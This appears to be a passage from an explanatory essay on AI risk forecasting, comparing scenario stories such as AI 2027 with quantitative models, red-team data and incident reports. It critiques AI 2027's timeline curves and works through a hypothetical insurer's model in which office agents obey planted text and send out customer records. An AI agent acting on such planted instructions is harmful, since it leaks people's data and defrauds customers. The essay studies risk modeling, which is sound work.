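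Writing a forecast as a series of conditional steps also shows which steps a piece of evidence applies to. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but not evidence about whether automated research will soon produce AI that beats experts at everything. That might not happen if, for example, data from other fields is hard to collect. Similarly, in the insurer's model, 400 tests of an agent don't measure how many customers pay false invoices.

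Whether a scenario seems accurate can also depend on which data it is checked against. In February, AI's progress on METR's programming tests was slightly ahead of a central path from the group's original model. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the AI 2027 forecast with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task length is 111 times the length OpenAI reports and 114 times the length Google reports. These results don't contradict each other, because company work is messier than a test. But the company data are probably the better check on a story about AI taking over research inside a company.

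Other groups start with variables and build stories from them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) identified 25 parameters that could shape AI's development before writing its five scenarios. This makes it harder to forget an important factor, but someone still has to notice events that no single factor covers, such as a complaint that reaches the wrong person.

### Test results and incidents

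For a model like the insurer's, a red team can measure how often an agent obeys planted text. Incident reports are better evidence about what thieves do with the records and how long firms take to notice, although they leave out undiscovered thefts.

AI companies run many red-team tests, but SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the twelve companies it reviewed had committed to using the results in its risk models, and none had published probability and severity scores for those models. Different companies already have parts of a scored risk model. The only risk model SaferAI found published in a framework is xAI's, which lists five steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but doesn't seem to apply the formula to particular scenarios.

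*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who used more than 12,000 real cases involving AI in cyberattacks to choose typical attack sequences. They asked experts which steps used at least 10 percent of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps required. Somebody could do the same for office agents, but the steps in Maureen's office would be easy to miss because they require no resources from the attacker.

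### False authority

The main objection to combining a story with a model is that numbers make a guess look like a finding. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal suggested that AI 2027 may have spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that seemed rigorous. titotal objected to people attaching rough models to science fiction and making life decisions based on the result, but not to either one on its own.

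One of the model's curves supports this complaint. The forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though its median was 2035. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the existing data. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder arrives in anywhere from less than a year to about ten years, or never.

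*The practical value of flawed models* offers a partial defense. It also calls the curve suspicious, and it describes simply setting the curve's probability to about zero while trying out the published code. Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of titotal's corrections but almost none of the arguments against making such models at all.

But published code only helps people who open it. The insurer would deserve titotal's criticism if it published only the $900,000 figure. The loss is $18,000 with all five inputs at their lowest values and about $18.4 million with all five at their highest. Both extremes are unlikely, but a reader who sees them won't mistake $900,000 for a measurement. titotal recommends plans that still work under extreme uncertainty, and the note by Maureen's phone is one, since it costs almost nothing and would help anywhere in that range.

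### What the conversion removes

Another objection is that converting a story into a model removes what made the story informative. This happened at Hadley, where the modeler discarded the nine days. The loss can also be harder to see, because one cause often affects several steps in a story. For example, Wray is too busy to sort out permissions, so he is probably also too busy to notice a theft.

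Suppose half of the insured firms are well run and half are overstretched. In the well-run firms, agents send out records 10 percent of the time and customers pay 20 percent of the time. In the overstretched ones, the figures are 50 and 80 percent. The averages are the same as in the original model, 30 and 50 percent, but the number of thefts rises from 18 to about 25. SaferAI acknowledges a similar gap in its own models, which don't account for a higher success rate attracting more criminals.

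The best reply is to keep the story next to the model and note why the modeler dropped each claim, so that someone can put it back. That takes little effort and would have saved the nine days.

Turning a story into a model doesn't help with claims that nobody can test. In AI 2027, a committee votes on whether to slow down, and no one can run that vote 400 times. AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises come closest, but a count of the players' votes would mostly reflect the players. Other people can write a rival story in which the committee behaves differently and argue about which is more believable. The group planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to AI 2027. Lifland said some people had sent them in, but they weren't as exciting as the group had hoped.
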